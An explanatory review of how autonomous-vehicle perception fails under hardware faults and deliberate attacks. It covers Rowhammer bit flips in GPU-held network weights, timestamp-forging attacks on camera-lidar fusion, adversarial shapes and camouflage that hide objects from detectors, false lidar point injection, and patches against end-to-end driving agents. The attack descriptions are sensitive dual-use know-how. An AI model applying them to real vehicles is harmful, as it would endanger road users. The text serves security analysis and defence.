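The weight 0.125 is 2⁻³, so E is 12, or 01100 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit changes E to 28 and the weight to 8,192, while flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight only to 0.1251. In the 32-bit format, flipping the first exponent bit turns 0.125 into about 4 × 10³⁷. Weights smaller than 2 have a 0 in that position, so a flip there makes them larger. A flip from 1 to 0 usually does less harm because it shrinks a large number to nearly zero, and networks already contain many such values.

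Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage from a flipped bit. Each weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a scale factor that many weights share. If the scale factor is 1/127, the weight 0.125 is stored as 16. Flipping the last bit gives 17, which represents 0.134, and flipping the first gives −112, which represents −0.88. The second error is serious, but no flip can push a weight far beyond the range from −1 to 1. However, the scale factor is often a floating-point number, and an error in it affects every weight that shares it.

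In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) simulated an accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks, and traced the effect of flipping one bit per run while one of four networks classified images. The answer changed only when the flip was in a high-order bit. In one example, a network misclassifies a truck as a bird.

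A chip's design can spread an error. An accelerator contains many small units that multiply and add, with buffers beside them that hold weights and image data for reuse. An error in the arithmetic affects one calculation, while an error in a buffer affects every calculation that reads the faulty value before new data replace it. In Eyeriss, the accelerator examined most closely, some of these buffers could raise the overall failure rate more than a hundredfold. Some network layers reduced large errors because they average each value with its neighbours.

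*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by the same group, lists its 2017 results alongside later measurements of how likely a single error is to change a network's output. The table shows some of them.

| Network | Number format | Place of the error | Chance of a changed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NiN | 32-bit floating point | chip's storage cells | 1.62% |
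| NiN | 16-bit floating point | chip's storage cells | 0.28% |
| AlexNet | 32-bit floating point | chip's storage cells | 0.38% |
| AlexNet | 16-bit floating point | chip's storage cells | 0.32% |
| AlexNet | 8-bit integer | output of one neuron | 0.8% |
| ResNet50 | 8-bit integer | output of one neuron | 0.25% |
| DAVE, a driving network | 32-bit fixed point | output of one neuron | 0.12% |

AlexNet's higher figure with 8-bit integers doesn't mean that integers are more fragile. An error in a neuron's output has already got past steps that might have absorbed an error deeper in the chip, so the two kinds of test aren't comparable. Within one kind of test, a format that can represent larger numbers generally did worse. The retrospective reports a 260-fold difference between two 32-bit formats, one with 21 bits for the size of the number and one with five. (It calls both floating-point, but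 the bit counts match its two fixed-point formats.)

Most errors therefore leave the output unchanged, but at its strictest level the safety standard ISO 26262 allows the whole chip fewer than 10 soft-error failures per billion hours. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, chips at that limit would fail about four times a year across the fleet. Li and colleagues found that an unprotected Eyeriss accelerator could exceed the limit by orders of magnitude, even though an accelerator is only one part of such a chip.

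### Bit errors in complete driving software

A changed output need not change how the car drives. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, in simulated traffic. They measured safety as

margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

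A fault counted as a hazard if it reduced a positive margin to zero or below. None of the 5,000 random faults injected over several weeks of testing caused a hazard. Of the single-bit faults, 1.93% altered a driving command, but the car recovered every time.

Jha and colleagues give three reasons why none of the 5,000 trials produced a hazard. The software recalculates its results 60 to 100 times a second, so a wrong value soon disappears. Filters and the control program smooth out sudden changes. In most scenes, the car also has enough room for a brief mistake. The result supports the system view, with two reservations. Zero hazards in 5,000 trials is compatible with a true hazard rate of up to about 0.06%. Also, 7.35% of the injected faults crashed or froze the software, and the researchers expected a backup system to take over in those cases.

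Random tests seldom hit the worst moment, so the researchers also searched for it. They listed 98,400 possible faults, each of which would set one output of a software module to its lowest or highest value. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days, so the researchers used a statistical model of how the modules influence each other to predict which faults would use up the margin. This took less than four hours and identified 561 faults. When the researchers injected these, 460 caused hazards, all in 68 of 7,200 scenes.

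In one of these scenes, the car was travelling on a highway at 33.5 metres per second when another car changed lanes in front of it and cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, the fault raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collided. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared from that speed, driving 0.3 metres per second faster lengthens the stopping distance by 2 metres.

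The search shows that the same fault can be harmless in one scene and cause a crash in another. But this isn't evidence that soft errors often cause crashes, because forcing a module's output to an extreme value is a much cruder fault than flipping a bit.

### Deliberate bit flips

An attacker can try to flip the bits that matter, whereas particles strike at random. Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in long rows of cells. If a program reads one row very often, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. Researchers had used it for years against the memory of ordinary processors. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics processor (GPU), NVIDIA's A6000 for workstations.

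The researchers found eight bits that they could flip. Their attack assumes that the attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim. The attacker reserves memory, looks for a weak bit, and releases that piece of memory just before the victim loads a neural network, so that one of the network's weights lands on the weak bit. They tested the attack on five image classifiers that used 16-bit weights. Flipping the first exponent bit of a single weight cut the classifiers' average accuracy from 71.3% to 0.1%, while flips in the fraction bits left it at 71.2%. These are the worst results of 50 attempts per network, but eight attempts were enough, on average, to remove more than 99% of the accuracy.

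The attack required the memory's error correction to be off, and it flipped no bits on two other NVIDIA GPUs. With 32-bit weights, none of the weak bits fell on the first exponent bit.

NVIDIA recommended switching on error correction, which repairs a single wrong bit in each small group of bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that this is not enough. Memory chips are designed to stop Rowhammer by checking for rows that programs read unusually often and restoring the charge in the rows next to them. Attackers divert this mechanism by also reading decoy rows. Earlier attacks on GPUs read each decoy as often as the rows that did the damage, whereas GPUThor reads the damaging rows far more often than the decoys.

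With error correction off, the number of flips per gigabyte on the A6000 rose from 16 with GPUHammer to about 114,000. The A5000 reached about 378,000. At such rates, two or three flips sometimes fall into the same group, which is more than the error-correcting code can repair. With error correction on, the A6000 had an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one disabled the GPU until it was reset. The researchers also used multi-bit errors to gain full control of the computer.

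Neither team attacked a car's computer, and GPUHammer's failure on two GPUs shows that success depends heavily on the memory chip. Strangers routinely share a GPU in a data centre, but an attacker would first have to break into a car's computer, as Tencent's researchers had done before they fed trial images to a Tesla's wiper network. Someone with that much access may have easier ways to cause harm. If the attack did work in a car, a disabled GPU would be easy to notice, so a backup could take over, but a single altered weight would produce no such warning.

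None of these experiments flipped bits in the computer of a physical vehicle. Jha and colleagues came closest, using driving software from industry but simulating the car and the traffic.

### The same network on different chips

Two computers can produce different results for the same scene even if neither makes an error. The differences begin before the images reach the neural network. Image signal processors vary in how they remove noise and adjust colours, so a new camera model can change every pixel slightly. Compressing images to record or transmit them also alters fine detail, so a network trained on compressed recordings may receive somewhat different images on the road.

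Reduced precision is another cause. Engineers often train a network with 32-bit or 16-bit numbers and then convert it to 8-bit integers, which need less time and energy. With weights between −1 and 1, the conversion typically changes each weight by about 0.0023. If the last layer of a detector adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by its weight, these changes mostly cancel out, but they still shift the sum by about 0.0023 × √1,000, or 0.07. Many detectors turn the sum z into a score with

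score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A pedestrian who scored 0.36 before the conversion could score 0.344 after it, and a threshold of 0.35 would then remove her box. The earlier layers also add rounding errors, though training that simulates the rounding can reduce the effect.

Compilers, which translate the network into instructions for a particular chip, usually cause smaller differences. One compiler may order additions differently from another, or combine a multiplication with an addition so that the chip rounds once instead of twice. These differences, like the rounding differences between two runs on the same chip, rarely change a detection.

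Such differences can persist over many frames rather than flicker, because the converted weights are the same in every frame. One version of a network may miss a pedestrian for as long as her score stays near the threshold, while the other detects her throughout. A tracker can't bridge a gap that long. Comparing the two versions' accuracy may not reveal the problem, since they can miss different people but the same number of them. Engineers would have to run the same recordings on the development computer and the car's computer and compare individual detections.

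### Correct answers that arrive late

The time a perception stack needs for a frame depends partly on the scene. Detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object and then examine each one, so a crowded street can mean more work. The removal of duplicate boxes also takes longer. If none of n boxes overlap, the software has to compare every pair:

comparisons = n(n − 1)/2

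That makes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. At ten nanoseconds each, 50 million comparisons take half a second on one processor core, though a GPU can do many of them at once.

An attacker could exploit this with an adversarial input that raises the scores of thousands of false boxes just above the threshold and keeps the boxes apart, so that the software can't discard them as duplicates. The detector might still find every real object, though too late. A limit on the number of boxes would cap the delay, but false boxes could then crowd out real ones. Detectors that don't need duplicate removal, such as YOLO26, avoid this weakness, but the tracker still has to match whatever boxes they output. A common matching algorithm can take eight times as long when the number of boxes doubles. The rule that a new track needs several detections in a row offers some protection,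 because false boxes that jump about would create few tracks.

Delays also build up without an attacker when several networks share a processor. In *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (February 2026), Liu, Shin and colleagues ran three networks on one data-centre GPU. One detected objects, one found lanes, and one divided the image into regions such as road and pavement. Recorded images arrived 30 times a second, and a fusion program combined the three results for each image.

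On average, the networks took 257, 311 and 366 milliseconds per image, but the combined result arrived 1,989 milliseconds after the image. While the slowest network processed one image, 11 more joined the queue, and the networks often worked on outdated images. Only 8.6% of the images got a combined result. At 30 mph, a car travels almost 27 metres in 1,989 milliseconds, nearly twice the 15 metres it needs to stop in the stop-sign simulation by Wang and colleagues.

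The researchers also measured how much of the scene the object detector reported in time. They first ran it on every image without a time limit, then counted how many of the detected objects the live system had placed correctly, with an IoU above 0.5. The table compares the original system with two improved versions.

| Version | Average delay of combined result | Images with a combined result | Objects reported in time |
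|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a queue of images | 1,989 ms | 8.6% | 14.7% |
| Skips outdated images | 434 ms | 8.1% | 55.8% |
| Full system, PP-DNN | 349 ms | 62.5% | 42.2% |

The first two versions used the same detector and processed almost the same number of images. Skipping outdated images nearly quadrupled the share of objects reported in time, so most of the original system's misses were correct detections of a scene that had since changed. PP-DNN also processes only selected parts of an image and predicts results for the images it skips. It produced far more combined results but reported fewer objects in time than skipping outdated images alone did.

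The delays are less certain because the reported figures conflict. Liu and colleagues give an average of 1,989 milliseconds for the original system's combined results, but they also report that 99% arrived within about 815 milliseconds and that the slowest took 2,072. In that case, the average could be no more than about 828 milliseconds. The share of objects reported in time doesn't depend on these figures and supports the same conclusion.

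### Sensor data from different moments

When only one sensor's data arrive late, as in the lidar test by Zhang and colleagues, the fusion program combines data from two different moments. To avoid this, each sensor attaches a timestamp to its data, and the fusion program looks for data with matching timestamps but doesn't check whether the contents match.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues exploit this in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* with an attack called DejaVu. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port or a flaw in the entertainment system. From there, the attacker can disturb the sensors' shared clocks, forge timestamps, or pose as a sensor and resend old data with a new timestamp, all without altering the content of any image or lidar scan.

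The researchers tested the effect on recorded drives from the KITTI dataset, where one frame lasts about a tenth of a second. They used MVXNet for detection and MMF-JDT for tracking, both of which combine camera and lidar data. The table gives average precision for detecting cars and a standard accuracy score for tracking them.

| Delay | Detection, lidar late | Detection, camera late | Tracking, lidar late | Tracking, camera late |
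|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 84.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| 1 frame | 9.7 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 72.4 |
| 2 frames | 3.7 | 84.1 | 80.8 | 42.9 |
| 3 frames | 1.9 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 22.1 |
| 5 frames | 1.0 | 84.0 | 80.5 | 7.3 |

Shahriar and colleagues found that detection depended mainly on the lidar and tracking on the camera. A detector has to place a box precisely in three dimensions, and lidar measures depth directly. They suggest that a tracker can work with less precise boxes but has to recognise the same car from frame to frame, and that the rich texture of an image is more useful for this than sparse lidar points. When the camera data arrived three frames late, the number of times the tracker confused one car with another rose from 10 to 78.

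The collapse in detection may be less serious in practice than it looks. If a car approaches at 10 metres per second, a lidar scan that is a tenth of a second old puts it 1 metre from its true position. For a car 4 metres long, the IoU is then 3/5, or 0.6, and KITTI usually counts a car as detected only if the IoU is at least 0.7. Many of the cars counted as missed were therefore probably in the output but in the wrong place, and a planner can do more with a box that is a metre off than with no box.

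When both sensors were five frames late, the tracking score was still 80.9, although the tracker's output was half a second out of date. A delay that both sensors share evidently doesn't lower the tracking score. But in the detection test, delaying both sensors by one frame was as bad as delaying the lidar alone. Some of the difference between lidar and camera may therefore come from how the two tasks were scored.

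BEVFusion, a newer detector that Autoware also uses, depended less on the lidar. On the nuScenes dataset, its average precision for cars fell from 88.8 to 82.2 when the camera data was one frame late, to 30.5 when the lidar data was late, and to 9.6 when both were late. Longer delays made almost no further difference. Older data should match the present scene even less well, so these figures may partly reflect how the delay was simulated.

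To see whether the attack would change a car's behaviour, the researchers ran the Autoware driving system in a simulator. The attacker posed as the car's three lidars and sent old scans just before the genuine ones were due, so that the fusion program would probably use them instead. In one run, the car did not detect an oncoming truck at a junction and hit it head-on. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed the car's estimate of its position, and the car ran into the kerb.

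The researchers tested the forged timestamps separately, on three small computers connected by the type of Ethernet that cars use. The timestamps made the fusion program combine images and scans from different moments, but the test ran at only one frame per second. The researchers haven't tried DejaVu on a physical vehicle, where irregular network delays could make it harder to time the false messages. The attacker would also have to learn how the target car's sensors and network are arranged.

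## Whether more sensors and more frames remove the weakness

A car can observe the same pedestrian with a camera and a lidar, and again in the next frame. Both forms of redundancy help only if the second observation doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

### Independent errors and shared causes

Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If their misses are independent, both miss her in 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, of frames. Cutting a single detector's miss rate a hundredfold would be very hard, so the argument for a second sensor is attractive.

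A shared cause weakens it. Say that it rains heavily 5% of the time, and that each detector misses the pedestrian in 10.5% of frames in the rain and 0.5% otherwise. Each still misses her in 1% of frames on average. But even if the two detectors err independently within each kind of weather, both miss her in

0.05 × 0.105² + 0.95 × 0.005² = 0.058%

of all frames, almost six times as often as before. In general, if two detectors each have a miss rate p and their misses have a correlation r, the share of frames in which both miss is

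p² + r·p·(1 − p)

In the rain example, the correlation r is only about 0.05. If r were 1, the second detector would add nothing. Weather happens to raise r, but an attacker can look for something that fools both sensors at once.

When the sensors disagree, the software needs a rule for which reading to accept. The table compares some simple rules, assuming that each sensor independently misses a real object in 1% of frames and reports a false object at a given place in 1% of frames.

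| The software reports an object if | Real object missed | False object reported |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor detects it | 1% | 1% |
| either of two sensors detects it | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| both of two sensors detect it | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| at least two of three sensors detect it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Accepting an object when either of two sensors reports it removes most misses but nearly doubles the false objects. It also lets an attacker create a false pedestrian by fooling only one sensor, which is how Nassi and colleagues suspect their projected pedestrian made a Tesla brake. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false objects but nearly doubles the misses, and an attacker can then hide a real pedestrian by fooling either sensor. If two of three sensors must agree, the attacker has to fool two for either attack, but the car needs three sensors that can each detect the object reliably.

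### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Early fusion combines the sensors' measurements before a network interprets them. The software must know exactly where the sensors sit relative to each other and when each took its measurement, so an attacker can disturb the result by delaying one sensor's data. An attacker can also inject false data that match in place and time, and the network then has no separate detections to compare.

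In feature-level fusion, separate network layers turn each sensor's data into features such as edges and shapes, and later layers combine them. Features preserve more information than finished bounding boxes, but the rule for resolving conflicts between sensors is part of the learned weights, where engineers can't easily inspect it. The network may also learn to rely mainly on one sensor. BEVFusion, for example, lost far more accuracy when its lidar data were late than when its camera data were. An attacker can then concentrate on the dominant sensor.

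Late fusion combines the separate detections made from each sensor's data, often with hand-written rules. Apollo and Autoware.AI both worked this way in 2021. Engineers can replace one detector without retraining the others, trace errors more easily and add safety rules. An attacker who knows the rules can use them to work out which sensor to fool, but can also succeed without knowing them by fooling all the sensors.

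Some systems combine the sensors in sequence. A camera detector draws a box around a car, and a lidar network then searches only the region of space that falls inside this box in the image. False lidar points elsewhere have no effect, but the lidar network can't find a car that the camera detector missed.

### A traffic cone that both sensors miss

Stickers change an object's colours but hardly affect lidar, while laser pulses aimed at a lidar are a poor way to fool a camera. An object's shape affects both, because moving part of its surface moves the lidar points and also changes the image. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this to design an object that neither sensor's network would detect. They started from a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and shifted the corner points of its surface to

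minimise the average over positions of (camera score + lidar score) + λ · roughness

The roughness term keeps the surface smooth enough to print, and each corner point could move by at most 2 centimetres in each direction.

The lidar network made this optimisation difficult. It divides space into cells and calculates such things as the number of points in each. A small movement of a point changes nothing until the point crosses into the next cell, so there is no gradient to follow. While optimising the shape, Cao and colleagues replaced this jump with a steep, smooth curve. For a cell of length L with its centre at c, and a point at u, they used the equivalent of

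inside = ½ − ½ · tanh(m(|u − c| − L/2))

This is close to 1 inside the cell and close to 0 outside, and m sets how steep the change is.

The tests covered cones, benches and toy cars in 100 recorded scenes, with four pairings of camera and lidar networks from Apollo and Autoware.AI. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for settling disagreements between them could have detected it. Attacks using cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and those using toy cars succeeded in at least 91% of scenes. Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, which suggests that ordinary wear would rarely have the same effect.

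In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame, so a tracker had no detections to track.

The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real vehicle detected a specially shaped block in one of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, where both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. They did not test a complete automated vehicle or a system with learned fusion.

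The attacker also needs to know the networks. Objects designed for one pairing of camera and lidar networks fooled another pairing about 75% of the time, but the four pairings came from just two camera and two lidar networks, so the two pairings usually shared a network. The success rate against an unfamiliar system could be much lower.

Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or sensors at different positions. Either would make the attacker's optimisation harder, but a radar echo also depends on an object's shape. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack in which specially designed objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar at the same time.

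### False points behind a real car

An attacker can sometimes defeat camera-lidar fusion without interfering with the camera. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, considered an attacker who could add up to 200 false lidar points but knew nothing about the car's networks. Adding points without regard to the camera image generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of four fusion networks. The fourth, EPNET, was more vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

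They then used the fact that a single camera shows a car's direction but not its distance. A box around a car 25 metres away would fit a larger vehicle at 32 metres just as well. All the places that fit the box form a pyramid-shaped region called a frustum, and false lidar points anywhere in it are consistent with the image.

In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 real points. The researchers added 20 random points 7 metres behind it, and the fusion network reported the car at the false position. That network allows only one object per camera box, so the false detection replaced the real one.

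Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven networks, three of which used only lidar. They could make a false object appear for nearly 100% of cars between 15 and 40 metres away. But they counted a car as vulnerable if any tested combination of distance and number of points worked, so that figure isn't the success rate of a typical attempt. An attacker on the road would have to pick a combination without knowing whether it would work.

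A test that included a tracker gives a better idea of what a single attack can do. The researchers injected 65 points ten times over two seconds, moving them slightly each time. The network detected the false car and the tracker accepted it eight times. The resulting track seemed to be heading for the victim's car, with about a second to impact.

In a separate test, false points made Apollo brake hard for an object that wasn't there. The researchers altered recorded sensor data, ran Apollo on it and replayed its commands in a simulator, so this was not a full closed-loop test.

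Existing defences did badly. One of them, CARLO, rejects an object if many laser beams seem to pass through it. Few beams reach the space behind a real car, so a false object there looks normal. More than 92% of the successful attacks still worked against every network tested.

In the physical demonstration, both the attack laser and the victim's lidar were stationary. Sato and colleagues have since injected at least 1,000 points into a lidar moving at 60 km/h, though only for lidars with predictable timing.

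A second measurement of distance could expose the contradiction. If two cameras are a metre apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car's position differs between their images by 40 pixels at 25 metres and by about 31 at 32 metres. Whether the software notices the contradiction depends on which data it checks. LIFE, a defence that uses stereo cameras, picks out features in the images and looks for matching lidar points. Hallyburton and colleagues argue, but have not tested, that LIFE would overlook false lidar points where it has picked no features.

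### How few studies attack fusion

In the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues cover in their April 2026 survey, researchers recommended fusion more than twice as often as they attacked it. Sixteen of the studies propose defences that use several sensors, often without evidence that the fusion would withstand the attack in question. Khan and colleagues count six attacks at the fusion level in one place and seven papers on attacking fusion systems in another. Three of those seven papers interfered with only one kind of sensor.

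The survey gives practical reasons. Attacking several sensors takes precise timing and expensive equipment, and few research groups have expertise in both laser hardware and machine learning. Khan and colleagues also blame a widespread assumption that redundancy is inherently secure.

Their own example projects an infrared image for the camera and adds false lidar points at the same place. They simulated only the intended result, by pasting pictures of pedestrians into recorded images and adding matching clusters of points to the lidar scans. In the one result they show, the network reported the false pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car.

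This is weak evidence about fusion. The survey describes PointPillars, the network it used, as a fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues list it as a lidar-only detector. If the standard version was used, the pasted picture made no difference, and the test shows only that a lidar network can detect an object in a realistic cluster of points. Khan and colleagues do not claim that the attack would work physically. Automotive cameras have filters that block most infrared light, and a strong laser can saturate the sensor instead of producing a clear picture.

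### Networks that combine several frames

Unlike a tracker, a temporal network combines features from several frames before it decides what is there. It can use an earlier view of a pedestrian whom a van now partly hides, and it can average out noise. If the noise in each frame's score has a standard deviation s, and the noise in any two frames has a correlation r, the average over n frames has a standard deviation of

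s · √((1 + (n − 1)·r) / n)

In the earlier example, the car's average score is one standard deviation above the threshold, so the detector misses it in 16% of frames. Averaging four independent frames would reduce the misses to about 2%. If the frames' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the misses would still be about 14%.

Memory can also carry an error forward. In the simplest form, the network updates its memory h with each new frame x:

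hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)·xₜ

With a = 0.8, one corrupted frame shifts the memory by only 20% of the error in that frame. If ten frames in a row contain the same error, the shift reaches 89% of that error. Five frames after the attack ends, it is still 29%. Real networks learn what to keep instead of using a fixed a, so they may discard an error sooner or give a single frame much more weight.

In 2022, researchers tested whether such a history of frames protects object detectors from attack. They used faint noise over the whole image and a patch covering one area, both calculated with full knowledge of the network. Altering only some of the frames was enough to fool the network, so the clean frames didn't reliably make up for the altered ones. After adversarial training, the network was about as accurate under both kinds of attack as an unattacked one.

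### A camouflaged car and six cameras

Many newer systems merge the images from all their cameras into one map of features as seen from above, called a bird's-eye view. The cameras mostly point in different directions, which widens the vehicle's view, but a given car usually appears in only one or two of them. Six cameras therefore don't provide six separate checks on the same car.

In October 2026, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, presented a camouflage that covers a whole car and targets this map. They ran a network called BEVFormer on simulated scenes with and without the car. The difference between the two maps is the trace that the car leaves in the features, and they optimised the paint to make this trace as small as possible:

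minimise the average of |B(with car) − B(without car)| near the car + β · roughness of the pattern

B stands for the features in the map. The words "near the car" are essential because the car occupies only about 3% of the map. Comparing the whole map left BEVFormer's average precision at 0.612, almost the same as the 0.618 for ordinary paint. Comparing only the area around the car lowered it to 0.191. A camouflage designed for detectors that use a single image lowered it only to 0.567.

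The researchers then printed both camouflages and applied them to a full-size Audi. The table gives the share of cars that each network detected in ordinary paint but missed with the camouflage.

| Network | Earlier single-image camouflage | New camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base (used to design the new one) | 30.0% | 49.6% |
| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
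| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The new camouflage worked best on a network it wasn't designed for, perhaps because all these networks depend on the same kind of map. As in the test with late lidar data, some of the misses may be objects that the network detected but put in the wrong place, since a detection counted only if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. For a car 4.8 metres long, a box that is 1.6 metres too far forward has an IoU of just 0.5.

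BEVFormer can reuse its map from earlier frames, but Lyu and colleagues did not compare results with and without this memory. They evaluated 150 samples for each paint, at various distances and angles, and did not test how a vehicle would drive. A miss rate of about 50% could mean that a tracker follows the car most of the time, or that it loses the car for half of every approach.

Retraining BEVFormer-base on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car restored its average precision to 0.615. The test used the same camouflage, so it is unclear how well the retrained network would detect a car with a different one.

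### Choosing a second source

A second source only has to fail at different times from the first to help against natural flicker. A lidar provides its own light, so changes in a camera's exposure don't affect it, and a camera can still see a distant car that returns only a few lidar points. A second camera beside the first has its own sensor noise but gets the same glare. Extra frames help with brief dips in the score, but much less with a dip that lasts as long as the glare.

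An attacker can choose what causes the error, so the second source has to measure something that the same trick doesn't change. Lidar is a good check against a sticker or a projected picture, and radar or stereo depth could check for false lidar points placed behind a real car. Extra frames help against interference that the attacker can't keep up, such as a laser that loses its aim. They help much less against a printed pattern or an altered cone, which stays in place throughout the approach. A second network that processes the same images is also a weak defence, since Crawford and colleagues found that strong alterations designed for one network usually affect similar ones too.

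To measure how often two sensors fail together, engineers have to count the frames in which both miss the same object rather than multiply the sensors' separate error rates. Even with no joint miss in 30,000 independent frames, the true rate could still be as high as 0.01%. Consecutive frames are far from independent, so half an hour of video showing the same few pedestrians, or 54,000 frames, would be worth far fewer than 30,000 independent frames.

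## Whether end-to-end and language-reading driving models share the weakness

An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a driving path or control command, so it may have no list of objects for a second sensor to confirm. Engineers train all the stages of the network together, and each stage passes learned features to the next instead of bounding boxes around detected objects.

This design removes some of the all-or-nothing decisions that cause flicker, such as the score threshold. If a pedestrian becomes slightly harder to recognise, the features that represent her weaken a little, and the path may hardly change. But the design also removes intermediate results that software could check or hold. There may be no track to preserve an object when detection briefly fails, and no box that a hand-written rule could reject for moving impossibly fast.

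### Paths that change between frames

Instability can then appear in the path itself. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane, and the model produces several candidate paths, scores them and follows the best. If passing on the left scores 0.51 and passing on the right 0.49, a slight change in the image can reverse the ranking and make the planned path jump to the other side of the van. Averaging the two paths, as a tracker averages positions, would steer the car into the van.

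*Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) steadies the plan by comparing candidate paths with earlier ones. It uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. If the new left-hand path is 0.2 metres from the previous path and the right-hand one is 3 metres from it, the comparison favours staying on the left. As with a tracker, this use of earlier paths could prolong an error if the previous path was wrong. The paper also introduces a measure of how consistent a model's predicted paths are.

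Attackers can target the scoring step directly. *Off the Rails* (2026) did so on recorded drives, using both printed-style patches and digital changes to the image. Patches lowered one planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, while digital changes lowered it substantially. The paper attributes the small drop from patches to the difficulty of making one patch work in many scenes, not to general robustness in the planner.

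### Patches that stop a car but don't steer it

Many end-to-end models still have ordinary software after the network. The model may predict waypoints, which are points on the path ahead, and leave the steering to a PID controller. This standard control program calculates a command from the angle e between the car's heading and the planned path:

steering = a·e + b·(sum of recent e) + c·(change in e)

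The first term passes on a wrong angle immediately, the second grows only if the error persists, and the third reacts most strongly to sudden jumps. The settings a, b and c determine whether the controller damps an unstable path or makes the car twitch.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested how much this surrounding software matters in three driving agents from the public leaderboard of CARLA, an open-source simulator. An agent is a complete driving program, including the network, the controller and any rules. NEAT and TCP predict waypoints, while Rails outputs control commands directly. The attacker knew the network's weights but nothing about the rest of the agent, and could place one patch in the scene.

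Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. With TCP, a patch of random noise did not stop the car, and neither did one optimised without allowing for lighting and colour. The researchers switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so the attack would probably be harder outdoors.

Steering attacks on TCP and NEAT failed at first. The patches changed the direction of the predicted path, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents have a rule that makes them steer towards the next GPS target on the route if its direction differs too much from that of the path. With this rule disabled in TCP, the patch made the car leave its lane.

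NEAT kept turning correctly even without the rule, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its PID controller. However, when they replaced the network's output with a constant left turn and disabled the rule, the controller let the car leave its lane, so it doesn't block wrong directions in general. The patch had only weakened the predicted right turn, and that error was probably too small to get past the controller.

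A GPS target shows where the car should go but not how fast, which may be why the rule didn't prevent false stops. It also doesn't prevent every steering attack. Wong and colleagues calculated that the rule alone makes such attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Elsewhere, the outcome depends on other factors. Earlier research also found that GPS-based rules can cause mistakes in ordinary driving.

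### Driving scores under camera attacks

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images but not the lidar data of two other CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. They simulated the blur that Poltergeist causes with sound, the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference causes, and faint digital changes that make object detectors report ghost objects. The attacker couldn't query either agent.

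The researchers scored each drive with

driving score = percentage of route completed × penalties

Each offence multiplies the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The simulator processed 20 frames a second, and the researchers altered either every frame or only some. The table shows the scores for blurred images.

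| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

When every frame was blurred, Transfuser collided 11 times and ran three red lights before it got stuck. When fewer than two frames a second were blurred, it still collided twice. A tracker could easily fill in for single bad frames that far apart, though it's unclear how much the blurred frames contributed to those two collisions.

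The results for the other two attacks are much less regular. Transfuser scored 23.4 when faint changes affected every frame but 1.1 when they affected every fourth frame. Interfuser scored 100 with medium electromagnetic interference in every frame, well above its score without an attack, because it had driven so cautiously in the unattacked run that it ran out of time.

These reversals are probably due largely to chance. Sahu and colleagues used one 1,130-metre route and give no spread for the scores. They also note that a slight change in one command can alter all the traffic that follows. A single unlucky collision with another car lowers a perfect score by 40 points, to 60. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to explain by chance, but the results for occasional interference would need repeated runs to confirm.

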